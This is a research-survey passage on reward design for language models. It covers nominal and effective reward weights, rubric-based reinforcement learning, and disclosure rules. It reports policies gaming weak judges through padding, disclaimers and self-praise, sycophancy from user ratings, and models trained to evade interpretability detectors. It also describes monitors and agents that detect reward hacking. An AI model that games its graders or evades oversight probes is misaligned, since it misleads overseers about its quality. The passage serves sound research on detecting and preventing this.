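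| Disputed point | Finding that would favour keeping interpretability out | Finding that would favour conditional use |
|---|---|---|
| Whether internal tools are needed as a test | They expose misconduct in models that passed every test of behaviour and reasoning | They add nothing to those tests, so there is little to lose |
| Whether evasion is easier than good conduct | The detector's readings fall much further than actual misconduct | Misconduct falls about as far as the readings |
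| Whether damage spreads | New probes and unrelated tools also fail on the trained model | New probes work as well as they did before training |
| Whether the problem grows | Evasion becomes more common with larger models and longer training | It stays rare as both increase |
| Whether developers check | Companies adopt the method without an independent test | Companies test first, publish the results and stop when a test fails |

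A single row of the table could be enough to strengthen either side's case. If one tool reliably kept working after a model was trained against the others, the case for a general ban would be weaker, even if ordinary probes failed. If evasion turned out to grow sharply with capability, that would be a strong reason to ban the method for the most advanced models, however well it worked on small ones.

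The rows on evasion and damage require researchers to know how much misconduct occurs, independently of any detector. They can measure this by building tasks with a known shortcut and using a program to check whether a policy took it. The critics worry most about deception that nobody planted and no program can recognise. Success on planted shortcuts does not show that a method can handle this harder case, though a method that fails on them is unlikely to deserve trust with anything subtler.

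## Whether published weights show what a reward favours

Weights alone aren't enough to predict what training will encourage, though supporters of named, weighted rewards expect people to use them that way. In the example from Wang, Xiong and colleagues, a reward that is 40% helpfulness and 60% length should teach a policy to pad its answers. But if the policy's replies were all the same length, the length score would have no effect on training, whatever its weight.

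### Nominal and effective weight

A quality indicator's nominal weight is its number in the published formula. The indicator's influence on the ranking of replies also depends on how much its scores vary between replies and whether they correlate with other indicators' scores.

Suppose a developer publishes the reward

$$R = 0.7\,H + 0.3\,L$$

where $H$ is a helpfulness score and $L$ is a score that rises with length. The policy's replies are all about equally helpful but differ greatly in length, so the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 0.05 for helpfulness and 0.40 for length. Multiplying by the weights gives 0.035 and 0.12. If the two scores are independent, the squares of these numbers add up to the variance of the reward:

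$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = 0.035^2 + 0.12^2 = 0.001225 + 0.0144 = 0.015625$$

Length accounts for 0.0144 of this, or 92%. Helpfulness has 70% of the nominal weight but accounts for only 8% of the variance.

When indicators are correlated, some of the variance comes from both together. A measure called the effective weight splits that part equally between them. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, trace it to psychometrics, the statistics of mental testing:

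$$\varepsilon_i = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w_i x_i,\, R)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}$$

Here $x_i$ is the score on indicator $i$ and $w_i$ is its nominal weight. The effective weights always add up to 1. In the example they depend on the correlation as follows:

| Correlation between helpfulness and length | Effective weight of helpfulness | Effective weight of length |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.08 | 1.08 |
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
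| +0.5 | 0.17 | 0.83 |

With a correlation of −0.5, helpfulness has a negative effective weight. The formula rewards helpfulness, but more helpful replies receive a lower reward on average because they tend to be shorter.

Paruolo and colleagues object that a number that can be negative is not a proper share of the variance. They prefer to calculate how much of the variance would disappear, on average, if one indicator stayed fixed. Their measure also handles nonlinear relationships. But because it is never negative, it would not show the reversal in this example, so an auditor would want both figures.

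The effective weight also predicts what changes early in training. Under the exact solution to the KL-regularised objective, a little optimisation raises the average score on indicator $i$ by about $\mathrm{Cov}(x_i, R)/\beta$. With independent indicators and $\beta = 1$, the average helpfulness score rises by $0.7 \times 0.05^2 = 0.00175$ and the average length score by $0.3 \times 0.40^2 = 0.048$. Multiplied by their nominal weights, these changes add 0.0012 and 0.0144 to the average reward, so 92% of the improvement comes from longer replies. After more training, the policy's replies may be quite different, so the developer would have to measure the spreads again.

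Nominal weights give an exchange rate between attributes. In this formula, a reply that loses 0.1 points of helpfulness can make up for it with 0.23 points of length. The weights don't show how often replies differ by those amounts.

A developer who wanted helpfulness to have 70% of the influence could change the weights to about 0.92 and 0.08. Correlations between scores can make such corrections harder. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a university dean who gives equal weight to staff scores for publications, teaching and administration. All three scores have the same spread, but teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, while publications are unrelated to either. The squared correlation with the total is then 0.66 for teaching and only 0.23 for publications, so teaching has almost three times the influence of publications despite the equal weights. *Purely analytic composites*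 (2026) describes the result as "unknown implicit weights". ProbeRM's five equal weights have the same problem, since its clarity and compliance scores overlap.

Paruolo and colleagues also examined six real indices, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables. In most cases, no set of non-negative weights could have given the indicators the importance the developers had declared.

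### How influence shifts during training

GRPO adds the indicators together before it standardises the total within each group of replies, so an indicator that varies widely can dominate the result. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *MO-GRPO* on English-to-Japanese translation, using one indicator for accuracy and another for how easy the Japanese was to read. The two had equal weight, but readability varied more.

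Ordinary GRPO training raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's readability score from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the trained model paraphrased the sentence in simple English instead of translating it, and scored 0.99 for readability. GPT-4o-mini, whose judgements were not used in training, preferred the trained model to the original in only 36% of comparisons. Two other trained models beat their originals in the same test, although their accuracy also fell slightly.

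To fix this, Ichihara and colleagues divide each reward by its own standard deviation before adding the rewards up. The Llama model then scored 0.66 for accuracy and 0.69 for readability, and the judge preferred it in 69% of comparisons. The fix is simple, but it can magnify noise. If a policy's replies really are equally helpful, a spread of 0.05 in their helpfulness scores may be mostly the scorer's error, and standardising would give that error as much influence as a real difference in another indicator.

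Some indicators also depend on each other by design. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, train models to write code with these seven weights:

| Indicator | Weight |
|---|---|
| Passes every test | 0.60 |
| Resembles the structure of a reference solution | 0.30 |
| Runs without errors | 0.25 |
| Runs faster than the reference | 0.20 |
| Correct format | 0.05 |
| Valid syntax | 0.05 |
| Compiles | 0.05 |

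A program can't pass the tests unless it has valid syntax, compiles and runs, so a passing program earns 0.95 from those four indicators, not 0.60. The speed reward is also available only to programs that pass. A program that runs but fails the tests can still earn up to 0.70 if it copies the reference's structure closely. A reader could work this out from the definitions, but not from the list of weights alone.

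The influence of these indicators changes as the policy improves. The formulas in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) imply that the weight on compiling has no effect once all the programs in a group compile. Which programs training favours then depends on the remaining indicators.

Adding an indicator can also weaken existing ones. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) cites this as one reason the GPT-4o update flattered users. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting the flattery. The primary signal could have lost influence even if its nominal weight had stayed the same.

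### Estimating what a trained reward model favours

An ordinary reward model has no list of weights, but researchers can estimate what it favours from its scores. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) did this for two open reward models from OpenAssistant, each with 435 million parameters. Both models trained on three collections of preferences about tasks such as summarising, and one also trained on the 160,800 preference pairs in HH-RLHF.

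GPT-4 Turbo labelled the replies in HH-RLHF for 19 features. Two of them, helpfulness and harmlessness, were the qualities that the dataset should teach. The other 17, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, were ones that a reward model might learn to favour by accident. The team then fitted a regression:

$$r_{ij} = \alpha_i + \sum_k \beta_k\, t_{ijk} + \text{error}$$

Here $r_{ij}$ is the reward model's score for reply $j$ to prompt $i$, and $t_{ijk}$ is 1 if the reply has feature $k$ and 0 otherwise. The term $\alpha_i$ accounts for anything that raises or lowers the scores of both replies to a prompt. The coefficient $\beta_k$, which Revel and colleagues call the feature imprint, estimates how many points a reply gains from having the feature when its other labelled features stay the same.

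The imprint of harmlessness was −0.85 in the reward model that had not been trained on HH-RLHF and +2.09 in the one that had. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The second model's scores ranged from −8.5 to 6.2, so 2.09 points is a substantial difference, and the change in harmlessness is in the direction the dataset's makers would have wanted.

In 26% of pairs, the second model still scored the reply that people had rejected higher, down from 43% for the first. Some of these disagreements may be the annotators' mistakes. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the annotators on 86% of the pairs that both reward models ranked as people did, but on only 34% of the pairs that both ranked the other way. The team also had a language model rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different tone without changing their meaning. Agreement with the human choices fell from 74% to 71%, and only a change in how positive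 the text sounded had a statistically clear effect.

These estimates depend on GPT-4 Turbo's labels, and Revel and colleagues found that other language models labelled some features differently. If the labelling model and the reward model misjudge harmlessness in the same way, the regression will not reveal it. The regression also can't show that a feature caused the higher score, since harmless replies may share another, unlabelled quality.

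An imprint is also closer to a nominal weight than to an effective one, because it measures how much the reward changes with a feature, not how often replies differ in that feature. Suppose half of a policy's replies are eloquent and 99% are harmless (both frequencies are invented), and the two features are independent. A yes-or-no feature that occurs with frequency $p$ has a variance of $p(1-p)$, so eloquence contributes $0.81^2 \times 0.25 = 0.164$ to the variance of the reward and harmlessness contributes $2.09^2 \times 0.0099 = 0.043$. Eloquence would then have almost four times as much influence, despite its much smaller imprint. SEAL measured its features on a fixed dataset, so a developer would have to repeat the measurement on the policy's own replies to find out what training would encourage.

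The method can only find features that somebody thought to label, and few people would have thought to label mentions of goblins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. The company traced this increase to a reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality that users could select. It compared outputs for the same task with and without a creature word, and found that the reward tended to favour the outputs with one in 76.2% of the datasets it audited.

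The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Training had applied the reward only to that personality, yet the habit spread to responses that didn't use it. A published list would have shown an indicator with a name like "playful style" and an accurate weight, and nobody would have guessed the result from that. Comparing outputs on the same task was a good way to confirm the suspicion, but users and employees had to notice the goblins first.

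### Weights that reflect reliability

Weights can also mislead because developers choose them for different reasons. In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) set them according to how reliable each score seems. They had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rate about 70,000 pairs of replies against each of ten safety rules, on subjects such as discrimination and privacy. They calculated the entropy of each rule's ratings, which is highest when the ratings are spread evenly over the scale.

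Rules with higher entropy were worse at picking the reply that people preferred. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on HH-RLHF, −0.96 on another safety dataset called PKU-SafeRLHF, and −0.93 on the two combined. ENCORE therefore gives such rules less weight:

$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}}$$

where $H_k$ is the entropy of rule $k$ and $\tau$, normally 2, controls how strong the penalty is. For example, a rule with an entropy of 1.5 gets about 61% of the weight of a rule with an entropy of 0.5.

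ENCORE scored 88.5 on the safety questions in RewardBench. The same reward model scored 85.5 with equal weights and 86.0 with a gating network like ArmoRM's. Of the five safety categories, the one containing requests that a model should not answer improved most over equal weights, from 79.4 to 91.9. With a different starting model, ENCORE scored 83.1 and equal weights 77.7. These are useful gains for a method that needs no extra training, but Li and colleagues tested only how well the reward model ranks replies and did not train a policy on it.

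The correlation is striking, but it comes from only ten rules, and low entropy doesn't guarantee a good rule. A rule that gave every reply the same rating would have zero entropy and get the largest weight, but it would not separate good replies from bad. Li and colleagues also prove that training would leave a high-entropy rule with a weight near zero, but their proof assumes rather than shows that such a rule does not rate better replies higher.

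ENCORE's weights are completely transparent but easy to misinterpret. A low weight on privacy might mean only that the judge's privacy ratings were widely spread, not that the developer cared little about privacy. A rule with concentrated ratings gets a larger weight, but its ratings may also vary less between replies, so the larger weight doesn't necessarily give it more influence. Readers can't infer the developer's priorities from the weights unless the developer explains how it chose them.

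### What adequate disclosure would contain

The table lists the information a reader would need to tell what a reward favours. The middle column gives this information for the helpfulness and length example, using invented figures where necessary. The last column compares the list with Reward Reports, which Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues proposed in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) as a form of documentation for systems that learn from feedback.

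| Item | Example | Covered by Reward Reports? |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Length is the number of tokens divided by 1,000, up to a maximum of 1 | Yes |
| Who or what scores each indicator | A named judge model with a published prompt scores helpfulness, and a program counts tokens | Partly, in a question about how designers measure each component |
| Scales | Both run from 0 to 1, with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.40 on the policy's replies | Partly, in a question about how designers scaled the terms |
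| Weights, and how they vary by prompt | 0.7 and 0.3 for every prompt | Partly, with no question about variation by prompt |
| Error rates | The judge agrees with experts on 83% of replies, and most of its errors favour the policy | Partly, in questions about validity and bias |
| Measured influence on real outputs | Length accounts for 92% of the variance in reward | No |
| Changes during training | Length's share fell to 60% after the developer changed the weights at step 300 | Partly, in a log of updates to the system |
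| Who chose the weights, and why | The product team, after comparing three settings on user ratings | Yes |

The most important gap is the measured influence of each term. Gilbert and colleagues ask how designers scaled several terms to combine them into one objective, and how they chose the scaling. The answers would give the nominal weights and a reason for them, but a developer could answer both questions honestly without noticing that length dominated the reward.

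Reward Reports are broader than this list in other respects, since they also cover known cases of reward hacking, who has a stake in the system, and how people can contest its decisions. They include a question about which measures designers use for oversight but leave out of the reward, and why. The answer would identify the held-out checks, so readers could tell from a later report whether a developer had started training on one of them.

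*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) had introduced reward reports as a companion to model cards and datasheets, which document trained models and datasets. Gilbert and colleagues add that designers should keep updating a report after the system's release, because its effects can change as people use it. They worked on an example with the designers of BlenderBot 3, a Meta chatbot that learned from user feedback. The example raised questions such as which outputs would lead the designers to take the chatbot offline and who could veto its public operation.

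### What developers publish

The EU's AI Act now requires some documentation of what a model's training rewards. Under *Annex XI*, providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that includes "what the model is designed to optimise for" and, where applicable, how the various parameters matter. Either a full account of the reward or a very brief one would fit that wording.

The *Model Documentation Form* in the EU's voluntary code of practice recommends 400 words for the design of the training process, including what it optimises for, and 200 more for why the provider made its main choices. The sample answer describes post-training on a dataset of human preferences "to align the model with human values", but gives no indicators or weights. Providers show these parts of the form only to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, and only on request, so the public and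 companies that build products on the model don't receive them.

Companies have also become less open in general. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 of them on their disclosures about topics from training data to the effects of their models. The average was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. The index changed its criteria and added new companies in 2025, so the two averages aren't strictly comparable.

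OpenAI's posts about the goblins and the flattery explain a good deal about how its rewards went wrong. The flattery post lists what the rewards assess, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. But neither post gives any weights, and both appeared after the models were released. Hu and colleagues published the definition of their code reward and every weight in it, as researchers often do. Their reward has seven parts that a program can compute, which makes it much easier to document than the reward for a commercial chatbot.

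### Gaming, trade secrets and false reassurance

Fuller disclosure would let auditors check a developer's stated priorities against its training. If a company claimed that accuracy mattered most in medical answers, an auditor could calculate accuracy's effective weight on medical prompts. A patients' group could object if length turned out to matter more. Measuring effective weights would also help the developer. If OpenAI had compared its primary signal's effective weight before and after adding the user ratings, it might have seen the problem before release.

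Publishing these details could help people outside the company exploit them. For example, an organised group that knew thumbs-up ratings had a large effective weight could rate replies to push the model towards its opinions. The policy doesn't need a published list to exploit the criteria, because training rewards it for doing so either way. Developers could reduce the risk from outsiders by publishing the definitions and measured influence of the criteria, while showing the exact prompts, thresholds and test cases only to auditors. They would still need to guard against organised voting, because people would still know that ratings matter.

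Companies also treat their rewards as trade secrets, with some reason, since a good reward can take many experiments to find. The EU's form keeps what regulators receive confidential, so a regulator can examine the weights without giving them to a competitor, but the people whom the model affects learn nothing. A summary of measured influence would be a reasonable compromise. Patients could learn that length outweighed accuracy without the company revealing how it scored either one. Companies also seem to be secretive partly by choice. In Wan and colleagues' index, IBM scored 95 while xAI and Midjourney scored 14, and they attribute such differences mainly to how much companies prioritise transparency.

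False reassurance is a more serious problem, because a detailed document can increase it. Paruolo and colleagues point out that people naturally read weights as statements of importance, but that this "can be grossly off the mark". A company that published weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for length would appear to care mostly about helpfulness. Publishing the effective weights beside the nominal ones would correct that impression, provided outsiders could recalculate the effective weights from a sample of real replies and scores.

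Even effective weights don't show whether a score called "accuracy" measures accuracy, and averaging them across prompts can hide large differences. If length accounted for 10% of the variance on medical questions and 95% on everything else, a single figure for all prompts would mislead anyone who cared about the medical answers. Developers would have to report influence separately for the kinds of prompt where mistakes matter most.

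## Whether policies meet the criteria without getting better

A policy can satisfy the criteria while its answers get worse, even when we know exactly how much each criterion influences the reward. Supporters of rubrics often claim that readable criteria make this less likely. *CDRRM* (2026), which proposes a way to generate rubrics, argues that training on an opaque reward function "inherently predisposes the model to reward hacking", whereas rubrics are transparent. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, argues that rubrics train models better because they keep feedback on each quality separate instead of merging it into one number.

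The survey also cites a proof that any fixed, finite list of criteria completely misses some possible true measure of quality. It uses the proof to argue against single scores, but the proof also applies to rubrics, which are fixed, finite lists. Several experiments in 2026 tested how much this matters in practice.

### A weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on medical and science questions, with a rubric for each prompt. For each subject, they trained one policy with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another with GPT-OSS-120B, with all other settings the same. GPT-4o-mini is the weaker judge but costs much less to run, which is partly why developers still use judges like it.

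Every 25 training steps, a panel of three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the policy's replies to 300 test prompts. The panel used the same rubrics as the training judge, and its scores never affected the reward. If the training judge's scores rise much faster than the panel's, the policy is probably benefiting from the training judge's mistakes.

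The exploitation rate measures this. It is the share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, N_k\, J_k}{\sum_k w_k\, N_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is a criterion's weight. $N_k$ is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but did not credit it 25 steps earlier, and $J_k$ is 1 if all three panel models reject it. If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%. A criterion that only two panel models reject counts as correct, so the measure is more likely to understate the problem than exaggerate it.

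| Subject | Training judge | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | Weak | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | Strong | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| Science | Strong | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

The weak judge's rate was already high at the first checkpoint, when the policy had barely trained, which means much of it was ordinary grading error. The rise during training is better evidence of reward hacking. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

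They conclude that a stronger judge reduces hacking without eliminating it. But the rate would also stay flat if the judge kept making mistakes that the policy had not learned to seek out. Some of the rejections may even be the panel's mistakes. On replies that medical and science experts had graded, the strong judge agreed with the experts about as well as the panel did, scoring roughly 80 out of 100 on a measure called macro-F1. The weak judge scored about 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The gap between the two judges was fairly small on these ready-made replies but became large once policies trained against them.

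Results were similar on HealthBench, a separate test with criteria written by physicians. The original model scored 0.214. The policy with the weak judge reached 0.293 at step 200 and then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. (The paper puts the loss at a quarter, but its scores give 19%.) The policy with the strong judge reached 0.316 by step 450.

### How the judges went wrong

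Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge had newly credited a criterion and the whole panel had rejected it. GPT-5.4 described the reason for each mistake in a sentence, and a smaller model sorted the sentences into three kinds of error. The examples here are invented:

| Error | Share of cases | Criterion | Reply that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a criterion | 36% | Recommends cool water and warns against ice | Recommends cool water only |
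| Treating something implied as stated | 35% | Explains why butter harms a burn | Advises against butter but gives no reason |
| Matching too loosely | 29% | Says to cool the burn for 20 minutes | Discusses cooling burns in general |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both judges and barely changed during training. The judges already had instructions to credit a criterion only if the reply met every part of it, so repeating that instruction is unlikely to help much. Splitting compound criteria into separate ones seems more promising.

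### Knowing when to stop

Running the panel throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a warning sign in the policy itself. At each checkpoint they put the rubric in the policy's instructions and had it write ten replies to each of 300 prompts. They then measured how probable the policy found these replies with the rubric in view and without it. The self-internalisation gap is the average difference:

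$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}\right]$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability of each token in a reply. If $\ell$ is −0.9 with the rubric and −1.2 without it, the gap is −0.3. As the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it, the gap moves towards zero.

In all four runs the gap correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97, and it came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The weak judge's score kept rising until about the end of training, so it didn't show when to stop. Across the three sizes of medical policy, stopping when the gap was closest to zero lost at most 0.13 points out of 100 on the panel's score, while choosing the checkpoint that the weak judge scored highest lost between 0.45 and 1.81. The benefit was small in these runs, but the gap can be measured without an outside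 grader.

The gap measures only how well a policy has learned the rubric. With the strong judges, it kept shrinking until the end of training, even though the policies had a problem that neither the gap nor the rubric scores showed.

### When the judge is right and the rubric is incomplete

A judge makes an error when it credits a criterion that the reply does not meet. A rubric has a gap when a reply can meet all the criteria and still be bad in a way they don't cover. For example, a reply about a burned hand might recommend cool water, explain when to see a doctor, and then add ten paragraphs of padding with two false claims. A judge could grade every criterion correctly and still give this reply full marks. A better judge would correct judging errors but not gaps in the rubric.

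To look for gaps, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model with the medical policy that had trained against the strong judge. When the three panel models graded with the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. When they graded without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubric, from 1 to 7, were:

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
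|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The graders without the rubric still had general instructions to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate reply. This disadvantages the trained policy's style, so the 78.4% may be somewhat inflated. It still seems reasonable to hold medical advice to that standard.

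The rubrics may be part of the cause, because about 90% of their weight went to things a reply should contain and under 9% to errors or other things it should avoid. During training, the policy went from satisfying 28% of the criteria about what to contain to 43%, but fell from 52% to 50% on those about what to avoid. Safety disclaimers increased most, from 26% to 60%. Replies grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. As policies satisfied more of the criteria about content, their replies contained more false claims, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed, so the extra errors seem to have come with the extra length.

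Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that these are correlations, and they did not train a policy on rubrics with more criteria about what to avoid. On HealthBench prompts, the trained policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. The researchers link this to HealthBench's more balanced criteria, but the policy never trained on those criteria and the graders who gave these ratings did not see them. A likelier reason is that replies to HealthBench prompts grew less, by 1.7 times instead of 2.8.

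### Whether adding up the criteria is at fault

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports the same reversal but attributes it to the weighted sum, which lets a policy make up for missing the most important advice by adding several easy items. Training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on medical rubrics raised its HealthBench rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained policy wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

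The team could detect the incentive before training. They edited the untrained model's replies to 300 medical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a specific item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

They then grouped the criteria, without changing their wording, so that a reply earned a group's points only if it met every criterion in the group. This recovered about a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria. A fuller version, which also cancelled a group's points for faults such as delaying urgent care, reached 36.8 and kept the rubric score at 35.0. Making replies 42% shorter hardly helped. The fuller version was still far below the original 54.1, so the weighted sum probably explains only part of the problem.

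Having the judge give one overall score for the whole list recovered nearly 40% of the loss, slightly more than grouping did, but it hides how the judge weighs the criteria. In this case, the more readable way of combining the criteria was also easier to game. The result comes from a small model in one subject. In writing and dialogue, judges who saw no rubric preferred the trained policies, so rubric training doesn't always cause this problem.

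### Planted biases

With a real judge, researchers can't easily tell which bias a policy has exploited or when it began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this difficulty by planting the biases themselves. Their test environment, CHERRL, adds a bonus to an ordinary judge's score:

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\, b$$

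where $b$ is 1 if the reply has a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The features were certain words, a warm tone, praise for the reply itself, and a rigid format. The policy trains on the biased score, while the researchers also record the clean one.

They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with each bias on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions. Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. They dated its start to the first training step where the two scores had clearly separated and the feature had become common in high-scoring replies. They tried twelve versions of the thresholds for "clearly separated" and "common", and used the starting step that came up most often.

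| Dataset | Bias | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Warm tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Rigid format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and bad replies during the first 60 steps. For instance, if 20% of good replies and 32% of bad ones contained self-praise, the odds would be 0.25 and 0.47, and the ratio 0.53. In both datasets, the higher the ratio, the sooner hacking began. When a feature often appears in good replies, rewarding those replies also trains the policy to produce the feature, so it receives the bonus more often. Training does not reinforce a feature in this way if it appears mostly in bad replies.

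However, each dataset provides only three points, and a feature's initial frequency must matter too, because a policy can't be rewarded for something it never writes. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that two of the biases produced no hacking because the features they favoured were rare. Difficulty also affected how fast hacking spread. The rigid format spread most slowly, and when they asked the original model for each feature, it produced the rigid format 66% of the time and each of the others at least 95% of the time.

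Hacking made the policies worse. Training on HealthBench with the clean score raised the model's result on that test from 42.8 to 47.4. Training with the self-praise bonus lowered it from 42.8 to 36.1.

Wang, Hao and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs for the onset of hacking. It can read the prompts, rubrics, replies and biased scores, but not the clean scores. It compares early and late replies, guesses what has changed, and narrows down when the change began. The best version found hacking in all six runs. Its estimates of the onset were off by a total of 120 steps, 82 of them from the rigid format, which emerged too gradually to date precisely. A simpler monitor that judged reasoning and answers one checkpoint at a time missed hacking in three of the six runs.

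The agent was better at identifying when the hacking occurred than at explaining it. For example, one run rewarded a warm tone, but the agent reported padding with "meta-commentary". All six runs contained hacking, so the test can't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The agent also had complete logs to work from after training, whereas a developer who wanted to stop a run in time would have to detect the change without seeing the later replies.

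### Removing criteria at random

A policy can learn to open every reply with a bulleted summary because a criterion such as "well organised" rewards it every time. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore removes a random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step. All the replies in a group are scored on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them fairly.

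Randomly removing criteria adds noise to the reward but, apart from effects of GRPO's rescaling, leaves the average direction of training unchanged. Suppose two replies each beat their group's average by 4 points, one because of a single criterion and the other by 1 point on each of four. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, both replies keep an average lead of 2 points, but the standard deviation of that lead is 2 for the first reply and 1 for the second. Noisier rewards may slow the learning of tricks that satisfy one criterion, though Yang, Guo and colleagues present this only as an intuition.

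They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and tested it on new questions with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stronger judge. Without dropout, the medical policy's score from the stronger judge peaked around step 240 and then fell, while its score from the training judge kept rising. The table gives the stronger judge's scores:

| Subject | Criteria removed | Best score | Average, steps 400–600 |
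|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine | About half | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science | About half | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout mainly slows the decline. In science, the score still fell 16 points from its peak with dropout, compared with 22 without it. Stopping the science run without dropout at its peak would produce a much better policy than training to the end with dropout, but the developer would need a reliable way to tell when to stop.

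The gains in medicine are also uncertain. Yang, Guo and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter medical policy twice with half the criteria removed, and the two runs averaged 26.2 and 23.1. The version trained with all the criteria averaged 23.2, so a difference of 2 or 3 points could be chance. The improvement in science is larger and appeared at all three model sizes they tested.

They also tried removing similarly worded criteria together, since a near-duplicate can keep rewarding the same trick. With an 8-billion-parameter model, this added 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science. Giving extra weight to the criteria on which replies differed most did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged, averaging 27.0 in medicine.

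### Attacking the rubric before training

Developers can also look for flaws in a rubric before any policy trains on it. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) had eleven language models write rubrics for questions that the supplied evidence could not answer. Another model then read each rubric and tried to write a dishonest reply that scored at least as well as an honest one. It succeeded on 8% to 26% of 150 questions, depending on which model had written the rubric.

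One question required the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, although the evidence included no prevention trials. One criterion in the generated rubric gave full credit for answering 0.0%, as if a lack of trials proved a lack of effect. A reply that gave this answer scored 100 out of 100, while an honest reply that explained the problem scored 36.

On the 45 hardest questions, rubrics written to match a prepared statement of what the evidence allowed were never exploited. However, the measured rates depend heavily on the checker used to identify dishonest replies. Three versions of the checker gave rates of 33%, 76% and 67% for the same rubrics and replies.

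*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses such attacks to repair rubrics. An attacker agent writes a reply that meets every criterion but fails the task. For example, a rubric that checks only whether a reply names Paris as the capital of France would accept a reply that also places Paris in Asia. If a second agent confirms that the fault is real and serious, a third revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad reply now scores lower and a reviewer approves the new criteria. The process runs for up to seven rounds.

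Across nine sets of paired replies, the better reply scored higher 77.1% of the time under the repaired rubrics, compared with 74.0% under the best rival method and 70.1% under unrepaired rubrics. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible faults instead of writing actual replies. The rubrics barely grew longer, so the improvement came from better criteria.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues then trained three policies, and RubricArmor gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures. Training with RubricArmor raised one 7-billion-parameter policy's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 28.9% to 33.6%, while training with unrepaired rubrics raised it to 30.2%. Its average score on difficult HealthBench questions rose from 28.9 to 32.2 with RubricArmor and to 29.6 with unrepaired rubrics.

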